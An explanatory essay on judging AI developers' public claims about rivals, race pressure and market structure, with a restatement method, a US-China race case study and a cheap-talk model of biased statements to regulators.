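# How to Weigh AI Developers' Public Claims About Competition and Races

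## What AI developers say about competition, and why it matters

AI developers are the companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They often tell governments, investors and the public how close their rivals are, how much pressure the race puts them under and how hard it is to enter their market. Officials and forecasters rely on these statements because developers have information that few others do, such as what their unreleased models can do, what their costs are and which customers are threatening to leave. Developers also stand to gain if their audience believes them.

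In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, warned US intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China. To keep pace, he said, OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and the Manhattan Project was the wartime program that built the first atomic bomb. One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retold it in May 2026.

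If China really had such a program and the officials did nothing, the United States risked falling behind in a technology with obvious military uses. If there was no program, paying would have meant giving one company billions to win a race that didn't exist, and perhaps provoking China into starting one.

The official's verdict doesn't settle which of these was the case, because it is a judgment about why Altman made the claim, not about whether China had a crash program. China did have a real and public ambition to lead in AI. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030. But a plan to lead an industry is very different from a bomb project, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need. The 2017 claim therefore looks badly overstated, and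 that conclusion doesn't depend on who made it.

In the theory of communication, the party that makes a statement is the *sender*, and the parties that might act on it are the *receivers*. Here, Altman was the sender and the officials were the receivers. The sender's *bias* is the gap between what the sender wants the receiver to believe or do and what would suit a fully informed receiver. If Altman wanted billions for OpenAI, and a fully informed official would have wanted to spend a tenth of that, the difference is Altman's bias, even if he was sincere.

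### Four kinds of claim

On May 14, 2026, Anthropic made a more careful claim than Altman's about how close a rival was. Its policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), puts the best US systems "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, and concedes that such estimates are uncertain. Anthropic adds that the US could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened export controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The argument for controls depends on Chinese developers being close enough to worry about and short enough of chips for controls to hold them back. As evidence of the chip shortage, Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

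Some developers also say that competition makes them move faster than they would like. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for a government-backed way to slow development, citing "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, so all press on. Anthropic has told investors something similar. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that, in the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic ties its success in large part to having the best frontier models and warns that capabilities may then "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. *Anthropic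 Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the same filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do much of the work of AI research.

From here on, a *race claim* is a statement that rivals are close or that competition forces a developer to move faster than it would choose. The two claims often appear together. Anthropic argues in its May paper that a neck-and-neck contest with China would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures. But one can be true without the other. A developer with a two-year lead over China might still feel desperate pressure from a company across town.

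A *market-structure claim* is about who competes with whom, how large their shares are and how easily newcomers can enter. OpenAI made one on September 24, 2025, when it told the office of Teresa Ribera, the European Union's antitrust chief, that it was difficult to compete with entrenched giants. It also urged regulators to stop large platforms from locking in their users, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags competition concerns to EU regulators* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's account of the meeting notes. Such a claim can be right about one layer of the industry and wrong about another. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy economies, finds that the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products run on) has been dynamic over the past three years, while hardware and data are structurally concentrated.

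The last kind of claim predicts what would follow if one developer slowed down. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier safety policy, under which it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company declines to commit to doing the latter alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world would end up less safe than if nobody had paused. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan,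 Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also writes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means the company changed a commitment because of a forecast. No leading developer has paused alone for a long time, so there is no precedent to check the forecast against. It has to rest on the other claims about competition. If rivals were years behind, or if customers would wait, a developer that paused alone would lose little.

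Who slows down also matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that *coordinated* pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the US lead. This is consistent with the claim that pausing alone would backfire, but it is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

### Who acts on these claims

People who forecast when AI will reach given levels of ability, and people who turn those forecasts into policy, need to know how long the lead is and how hard developers are pushing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk from advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He concludes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as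 possible and try hard for an international deal. Amodei also wants to slow down and talk to China, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first. Both arguments rely on the premise that China is not far behind, so both need reworking if that premise is wrong.

Competition authorities have to assess claims about market structure while the market is still forming. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, complains that American, European and British regulators have opened investigations into AI before anyone could identify significant harm to competition. An authority that moves this early has little history to go on, so it depends more on what companies tell it.

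Legislators hear such claims when they consider safety rules, export controls and subsidies. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned on a website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. People have therefore used the idea of a US-China race to argue for both more and less government action.

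### What a statement is worth as evidence

The *likelihood ratio* is the usual measure of how far a receiver's opinion should move on hearing one of these claims. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence here is just the fact that this person made this statement. The receiver updates by multiplying their prior odds for the claim by the ratio.

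Suppose that in 2017 an official is about to meet a company founder who wants government money. She thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a crash program to build AGI. (All the figures here are invented.) Saying that the program exists helps the founder's pitch equally well whether or not it does, so he is 60% likely to say it either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.6, or 1, so his claim should leave her estimate at 10%.

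Now suppose the founder is a bit more careful because he knows her agency can check his story. If there were no program, he would tell it only 20% of the time. The ratio is now 3, the odds become 3 to 9, and her estimate rises to 25%. His motive and words are the same, but the words now carry some information because he would have been less likely to say them if they were false.

People rightly distrust a sales pitch when the seller would make it whether or not it was true, because it then gives them no evidence. One warning sign is a developer attaching the same claim to every request. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's account, invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. That pattern doesn't prove insincerity, but a sincere claim about a race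 is no more informative than an invented one if the speaker would believe it regardless of the evidence.

In the first case, though, the official's estimate stays at 10%. It doesn't fall just because the founder had something to sell. To lower it, she would need a specific reason to think the ratio is below 1, meaning that the founder was *more* likely to tell the story if it was false than if it was true. She would have such a reason if, for instance, he would have brought documents had the program been real, but he came with only an assertion.

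The dispute over chip exports shows why a company's motive for making a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that want the chips, calls the controls "incredibly successful". Both companies have a financial interest in the answer. If that interest made their claims false, both would be wrong. But the controls must either help or hurt the American position, unless they make no difference at all, so one company is probably closer to the truth. Finding out which one requires looking at evidence about chips and models.

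A speaker's motive also gives less cause to doubt the reasons they offer than to doubt a claim that rests on their word alone. When Anthropic cites the figure of 4% for Huawei, a skeptic can check it against the two companies' production plans. Anthropic's interest in export controls can't change the result, though it may well explain why Anthropic chose that figure over another.

*Discounting* a statement means giving it the weight it would deserve if one knew how the speaker's interests had shaped it. That weight can be very small, but it need not be zero.

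### Believing too much and dismissing too much

The harm from believing developers' claims too readily is easiest to see where money or rules are at stake. A legislature may fund a race that isn't happening, or drop a safety requirement for fear of a rival who is further behind than claimed. An antitrust authority may protect one complainant from competition. Believing in a race can also help create one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the US published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If those people lose the argument, the race becomes more real than it was when American companies first described it.

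Dismissing too much looks more respectable than believing too much, because skeptics seem hard to fool. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, from July 2025, concludes that the race is "more a convenient fiction" than a conflict whose outcome matters. Yet the same article reports that most technology experts saw China catching up, with the US ahead by a couple of years at most and perhaps by only months. Axios argues that a lead means little when innovations spread quickly. That could be right, but it doesn't refute the claim that the lead is short. A lawmaker who dismissed that claim as part of the "fiction" might write a rule that binds only American developers without considering how a gap of a few months would change its effects.

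Forecasters can make the same mistake with statements about race pressure. If they dismiss every such statement as marketing, they will also dismiss Anthropic's warning to its own investors that capabilities may outrun its safety measures, and will then tend to expect more patience from developers than they are likely to show. OpenAI had an obvious interest in complaining about entrenched giants, but the OECD also sees a risk that incumbents will become entrenched in the long run. A competition authority that ignored the complaint because it came from OpenAI could find the market much harder to reopen by the time the harm was clear.

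## Restating the claim and finding the speaker's interests

Anyone weighing a claim about competition first has to restate it so that evidence could count against it. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes him and also Congressman John Moolenaar, who called it essential to keep "a decisive lead". Both men may be right, but neither statement specifies what would end the race, how far apart the competitors are, or what result would count as losing.

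The rewriting takes four steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate propositions, and set aside any value judgment, such as "must".
2. Label each proposition as a fact, a forecast, a stated intention or a counterfactual (what would happen if someone acted differently).
3. Give each one a measure, a date and a threshold.
4. Ask the speaker, where possible, which version they accept.

The labels matter because each kind of proposition needs different evidence. A receiver can check a fact now, but has to judge a forecast by the reasoning and track record behind it. Plans and budgets are evidence of an intention, though the intention may change. Counterfactuals are the hardest to check because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise.

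"We are in a race we must not lose" might be restated as a forecast that a Chinese developer will release the world's best model, as measured by an agreed set of tests, before the end of 2028. It might also contain a claim about intention, that China's government is trying to build AGI before the United States does. If the speaker is arguing against a safety bill, it might also contain a counterfactual claim that passing the bill would shorten the American lead by at least three months. Someone could easily accept the first of these claims and reject the other two. If the speaker won't accept any such restatement, forecasters can't use the original statement.

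### A real sentence, worked through

Anthropic's May 2026 paper on China contains a much better sentence than Alperovitch's, but it still needs work. Anthropic writes that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if the US and its allies act now on two problems. The first is that Chinese developers smuggle American chips or rent them in foreign data centers. The second is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

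The sentence includes no measure of the lead, and Anthropic doesn't pick a test of how capable a model is. In its optimistic scenario for 2028, American companies release models with major new abilities that year, and China doesn't have similar abilities until 2029 or 2030. This suggests measuring the lead as the time between an American model that can do something new and the first Chinese model that can do the same. The length of the lead then depends on which release date is used. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and counting from that date gives a longer lead than counting from the day when anyone could buy an equally good model.

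The condition is also vague. "Act now" could mean passing laws or stopping the smuggling. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the legal loophole that lets Chinese companies rent controlled chips abroad, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic wrote. If Congress passed everything Anthropic wants and the lead stayed short, Anthropic could say that enforcement had failed. To prevent this, the condition has to be defined in advance.

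A reasonable restatement would be:

- Fact: in May 2026, the best Chinese models were at least three months behind the best American ones.
- Fact about causes: without smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, they would have been much further behind.
- Forecast if nothing changes: at the end of 2028 the lead will be under six months.
- Forecast if Congress closes the rental gap, outlaws distillation and funds enforcement by mid-2027: at the end of 2028 the lead will be at least 12 months, and it will still be that long a year later.

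The thresholds of three and six months are a guess at what Anthropic means by "several months" and "a few months". The estimated effect of Congress acting is the difference between the two forecasts, but we can observe only one of the two outcomes. If Congress acts and the lead in 2028 is 14 months, that would fit Anthropic's argument, but American companies could also have pulled ahead for another reason, such as better automation of their own research.

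The phrase "may be possible" is still a problem, because neither a four-month lead in 2028 nor a two-year lead would contradict it. A regulator should ask Anthropic for a probability. Strict controls might be worth having for a 20% chance of a one-year lead, but the case for them would be quite different at 80%.

The sentence contains no claim about anyone's intentions, but the wider argument relies on one. Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Much of the dispute over the race narrative, discussed below, is about whether the party wants to lead in AI generally or to reach AGI first.

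### What the speaker gains from each audience

Once the propositions are written out, one can ask what the speaker would gain if a given audience believed them. For a typical developer, the answers look roughly like this:

| Audience | What the developer wants from it | Belief that would profit the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Competition authorities | Approval of its deals, or action against a larger company | The market is open and contested, and any dominant company is someone else |
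| Security officials | Contracts, subsidies, limits on foreign rivals | A foreign rival is close, and the developer can beat it with help |
| Investors | Money at a high valuation | The market is enormous and the developer will hold a large share for years |
| Customers | Long contracts | Its models are the best and will stay that way |
| Recruits | Scarce talent | The most important work happens here |
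| Rivals | Less aggressive competition, or a joint slowdown | Nobody can outspend it, but it would hold back if others did |

A developer may want different audiences to hold conflicting beliefs about its competition. Investors will pay more for a company they expect to dominate its market, but the same expectation would give a competition authority a reason to investigate. Security officials may fund a developer because a rival is close behind it, but that rival should worry anyone about to buy the developer's shares. Public statements reach all these audiences at once, which limits how far a developer can tailor them to each one.

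Which belief benefits a developer also depends on what it wants from its audience. A developer complaining to an antitrust office about a larger company gains if officials think the market is closing, but if the same office is examining the developer's own partnerships, the developer gains if they think the market is wide open. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that industry and national security figures use the race with China to push back against competition and privacy rules and to win state support for AI. A large American company using a race claim this way in an antitrust case gains if officials believe that restraining it would help China.

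Speakers can have interests besides money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Its founders will jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so their convictions matter a lot. A founder who thinks it would be catastrophic for authoritarian governments to have powerful AI has a reason to stress how close China is, even if the company earns nothing from it.

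### One company, several audiences

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. A company's total addressable market is the annual revenue it would have if it captured its whole market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate shows how far AI's funny numbers*, reports that Anthropic based the figure on all the work AI models could do, rather than on what businesses now spend on software. The total is close to the annual output of the US economy. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market*, reports that the figure was meant to support a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure.

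While one audience hears about a vast opportunity, Anthropic tells policymakers that Chinese developers are close behind and could catch up or even take the lead if Washington does nothing.

The two claims don't contradict each other once they are restated. The $30 trillion is the size of a possible market, regardless of who wins it. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC whom Nolan interviewed, accepted the logic of counting the labor that AI could replace, but noted that cheaper open-source systems could cut into Anthropic's share, which is where the two claims are in tension. In the bad scenario of Anthropic's policy paper, Chinese companies win customers around the world with cheap models that are good enough. An investor who took this scenario seriously should expect Anthropic to capture less of the $30 trillion, or to capture it at lower prices.

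Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that tighter AI regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. Amodei has told the public that a coordinated slowdown need not make the US lose its lead. These statements are compatible, since a company can expect one outcome and warn of the other. Companies also fill prospectuses with risks because they fear lawsuits over anything they left out, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's. Still, a legislator who has heard only Amodei's reassurance should ask how likely Anthropic thinks the outcome it warns investors about is.

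Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, sees a difference in tone as well. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal company with a grand mission. But he finds that its position on slowing down is the same as in public. Apart from accepting outside evaluators, Anthropic says it won't pace itself unless the whole industry does. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the position is convenient for Anthropic with both audiences. Anthropic can use it to explain to the public why it hasn't slowed down and to assure investors that it won't give up revenue on its own.

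OpenAI describes its competitive position differently to different audiences. In 2025, it told European antitrust officials that it was a challenger struggling against much larger, entrenched companies. At a Senate hearing that May, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents alongside senators' calls to beat China. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI presented itself as part of an American effort that had to prevail over Chinese AI.

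Again, these claims could all be true because they concern different rivals. OpenAI might trail Google in reaching consumers and still be well ahead of any Chinese company. But its requests are in tension. OpenAI wants European regulators to restrain large platforms, and the usual argument against restraining American platforms is that it would help China. An official who fully accepted the race argument would have a reason to protect the companies OpenAI complains about. Parekh expects OpenAI to list its shares in 2027, and readers could then use its prospectus to compare what it tells investors with its other public claims, as they can with Anthropic's now.

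### The narrative of a US-China race

In 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Yi-Ling Liu and Coleman Snell completed a documentary history of how technology companies have used the race with China to advance their policy agendas. In a companion article for Transformer, Liu compares companies' advertisements, congressional testimony and submissions to government since 2017 with what the same companies were asking for or selling.

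The requests vary widely. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the US on AI. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and the data-analysis company Palantir, which made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2025 a group that Meta funds ran advertisements about the race while opposing state AI laws. In its submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI used the race to argue for faster data center construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules.

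Wang's figure shows why restating the claim comes first. It measures spending, but it's unclear whether that means military, government or total spending, and the answer could completely change the comparison.

This history, like the many mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, doesn't show that companies are insincere, since a company that believed in a race would also want help winning it. Better evidence would come from a speaker whose claims changed when their interests did. The article has one suggestive case. Two years before he warned senators about Chinese competitors, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square as part of an effort to court the Chinese government. Facebook's interests had changed by the time of the warning, but China's technology companies had also grown.

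People in Washington have drawn opposite policies from the same event. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". He used the release to call for a bipartisan effort on AI. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to repeal the Biden administration's order on AI. Agreeing that there is a race therefore settles very little, because the dispute is about how a given policy would affect it.

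Critics of the narrative also make the stronger claim that the race itself is largely imaginary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a version in which the race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and the only real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying "US-associated actors" were almost entirely responsible for building and promoting the idea that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

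Their evidence is mainly about China's intentions. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI, and its current five-year plan mentions only exploring paths toward it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly running several other races, such as one in efficiency. Funding is further evidence. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

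These facts deserve different weights. A government that was secretly racing to AGI might well leave that goal out of its published plans, so its absence from the AI+ Initiative is only weak evidence. The lack of any move to concentrate the country's computing power is stronger evidence, because such a move would be hard to hide. The low spending is ambiguous. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power makes little sense for Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that's the reason, the companies' modest aims are partly a result of export controls and could grow if the controls were lifted.

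Some Chinese developers do say they want AGI. Transformer names the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, and Chan's testimony mentions DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies also have investors and recruits to impress, so their statements need the same discounting as Altman's, but we can no longer say that only Americans talk this way.

People other than AI developers also describe AI as a race or competition. Yujia He and Richard Heeks, in a review of academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war", trace the idea largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as a security matter, but they also record the charge that it serves technology companies and defense contractors. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Even Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a critique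 of American strategy, grants that the competition is real.

Sincere belief is also common. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who found President Biden's senior officials blunter about beating China in private than in public. If the race had been only a public justification, one would expect the opposite. But sincere officials can still be wrong, and these officials didn't reach their view independently of industry. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission that shaped much of Washington's thinking in 2021, and Transformer describes the commission as full of industry insiders.

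When the claims are restated, Anthropic and the critics disagree about less than their language suggests. Anthropic writes that "race" wrongly implies a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over the abilities of models, their use at home, their spread abroad and political stability. It cites the AI+ Initiative as evidence that Beijing is competing hard to put AI to use, while critics cite the same document to show that China isn't racing to AGI. Both readings can be right. The critics have cast serious doubt on the idea that China has a state project to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world with it. They haven't shown that Chinese models are far behind, which would have to be measured.

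### Anthropic, Nvidia and chip exports

Nvidia and Anthropic have opposing interests in the dispute over selling AI chips to China, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese buyers. Anthropic also buys computing power, with commitments that Mowshowitz puts at about $800 billion, so it may gain if fewer buyers compete for chips.

At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling these chips to China "is mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, disagreed. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that she accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread AI built on American technology. Governments can also have a stake. The Trump administration planned to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from chip sales to China.

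Part of the disagreement is over what winning means. David Sacks defined it as a world that runs on American technology, which one could measure by the share of the world's AI that runs on American chips. Anthropic mostly measures the lead in models. Controls could lengthen that lead while reducing the share of American chips. Each side would then be right by its own measure, and a regulator would have to decide which measure matters more.

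They also disagree about whether controls push China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Anthropic sees little evidence of this and notes that Beijing began its big chip programs years before the controls. That weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since the controls could still have sped those programs up. Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who complain about the shortage of chips, and suspects that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence Washington. This suspicion is reasonable, but the executives have interests too, because a shortage of American chips is a convenient explanation for a company whose models are behind.

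Interests don't predict every position. The Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed stronger controls, although all three companies compete with Chinese AI developers. A company's position can also change when its leader does. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia when it called the controls "misguided", resigned in November 2026, so an official citing Nvidia's view should check its date.

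### Who funds the critics

People who call the race a fiction also have interests. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Yi-Ling Liu is a resident journalist. Her co-author, Hashim, edits Transformer. Readers might expect an outlet with this funder to favor AI regulation, and the article's sharpest criticism is of companies that cite China as a reason not to regulate.

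But the same foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. It also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organizations that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's strategy toward China. Liu criticizes that strategy and names Amodei as a key promoter of the ideas behind it. On export controls, then, she was arguing against the side her funder had supported, so her criticism is somewhat more credible there than in the passages on regulation. We know about these ties because the article discloses them.

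A speaker's former employers matter too. A collection of essays from Cambridge University warns that describing AI as an arms race can become self-fulfilling. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the collection, was the first global head of policy at DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. She may know better than most outsiders how a developer talks to governments, but she may also have loyalties or grievances from her time there.

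## How much a costless statement can convey

Suppose a regulator knows what a developer wants her to believe, and the developer tells her that competition is forcing it to rush. She can't check this, and the developer faces no penalty if it's false. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can carry information, even from an interested party, if the two sides' interests are close enough. The information is always coarse, because the sender in effect reports only which of a few ranges the truth lies in.

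### The model, step by step

The sender (a developer) first learns the *state*, the fact that the receiver (a regulator) needs. Here the state is the race pressure on the developer, from 0 (none) to 100 (it would drop any precaution to keep up). The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The developer then sends a message, anything from one word to a long report. Finally, the regulator estimates the pressure and acts on that estimate, for example by deciding how much leeway to allow in a safety rule.

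She wants her estimate to be right, while the developer wants it to be 10 points too high, whatever the truth is. This 10-point gap is the bias, usually written *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between her estimate and the one that side wants, and both sides know this.

If the regulator believed the developer's number, a developer under pressure of 40 would say 50. She could subtract 10 from whatever she heard, but then the developer would say 60. The developer can add back any fixed correction she makes, up to the scale's maximum of 100. So they can't keep using these numbers to communicate precisely.

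The developer can still communicate truthfully with the regulator in vague terms. Suppose it says only "low" or "high", and the regulator takes "low" to mean pressure of 0 to 30 and "high" to mean 30 to 100. Her best estimates are the middles of those ranges, 15 and 65. A developer under pressure of 20 would like her to think 30. An estimate of 15 is 15 points too low for it and 65 is 35 points too high, so it truthfully says "low". At 35 it would like her to think 45, which is closer to 65 than to 15, so it truthfully says "high". In both cases, lying would move her estimate further from the one the developer wants.

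The cutoff has to be 30. A developer at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, so the estimate it wants must lie halfway between the two estimates it can get. If the cutoff is *c*, those two are *c*/2 and (*c* + 100)/2, and their midpoint is *c*/2 + 25. Setting this equal to *c* + 10, the estimate the developer wants, gives *c* = 30.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the same case on a scale from 0 to 1. When the results are converted to points, one word from the developer that nobody can verify reduces the regulator's variance (the average squared error of her best estimate) from about 833 to about 308, a fall of 63%.

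"Low" is more informative than "high", though, because the developer says "high" 70% of the time. "Low" moves the official's estimate from 50 down to 15, while "high" moves it up only to 65. When Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says that competitors are "blazing ahead", an official should treat it as a "high" and raise her estimate a little, but by much less than the words suggest.

### How fast the information disappears

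The same reasoning gives the largest number of messages for any bias. Take three neighboring cutoffs *x*, *y* and *z*, so that one range runs from *x* to *y* and the next from *y* to *z*. The receiver's estimates are (*x* + *y*)/2 and (*y* + *z*)/2. A sender exactly at *y* wants *y* + *b* and must be indifferent between them, so

*y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4, which rearranges to *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*.

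Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has length *L*, then *N* ranges have a total length of *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. That total must equal 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and *L* must be positive, so *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) states that the bias must therefore be under 1/4 for two messages, under 1/12 for three and under 1/24 for four.

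On the 100-point scale, the best the regulator can hope for is:

| Developer's bias, in points | Ranges she can tell apart | Fall in her variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 | 92% |
| 5 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 | 81% |
| 10 | 0–30, 30–100 | 63% |
| 20 | 0–10, 10–100 | 27% |
| 25 or more | none | 0% |

At a bias of 25, the cutoff between "low" and "high" reaches zero. Even a developer under no pressure would do as well by saying "high", so every developer says it and the word conveys no information.

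On average, the developer gains nothing from its bias, because the regulator corrects for it and her estimates are right on average. Blume and colleagues' figures imply that the developer bears the full loss from her errors, plus a further loss of *b* squared. A developer whose claim is true would therefore welcome a way to prove it.

These limits apply to direct conversation, and some unreliability in the channel can help. Blume and colleagues describe a game by Roger Myerson in which the sender can use only a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases it in just one of two possible situations. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is, but if it doesn't, she can't be sure whether the sender released it. That doubt makes a sender who would have conveyed nothing with a reliable messenger willing to be honest. In their own model, a small chance of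 error improves the outcome at almost every bias, and some communication is possible even when the bias is between 25 and 50 points. At a bias of 10, though, their example with errors cuts the regulator's variance by 64% instead of 63%, which is too small a gain to justify making the channel less reliable.

### When talk conveys nothing

Even when the developer's bias is small, its statements may convey nothing. If the regulator ignores everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if it doesn't, she is right to ignore them. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that this "babbling" outcome is always possible, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

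There are reasons to expect the more informative outcome instead. Blume and colleagues cite work in which lying has a small cost, or in which a few senders are honest and a few receivers naive. As those departures from the basic model shrink towards zero, only the outcome with the most messages remains. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof of the underlying theorem but supplied a correct one.

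The problem is worse when the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. A developer with a bias of 10 sometimes prefers "low" because "high" would raise the estimate further than it wants. If no estimate is too high for developers, they all send whichever message produces the highest one, and the regulator learns nothing from it. Sobel's example is a job applicant who says he is talented. Every applicant wants the higher wage, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

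So before using the table, a regulator should ask whether the developer could ever want her to think the pressure is lower. A company asking for money to beat China, as OpenAI was in 2017, usually couldn't. But a company arguing against a safety rule could, because if it convinced her that the pressure was 100, she might conclude that it couldn't be trusted with any safety decisions and take them away. It would like her to think the pressure is strong but not overwhelming, so she can learn something from what it says.

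### Speaking to two audiences at once

Developers' public statements reach investors and regulators at the same time. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a sender who knows which of two situations is true and speaks to two receivers, who each choose between two actions. They found that adding a second audience can make a statement more honest or less honest.

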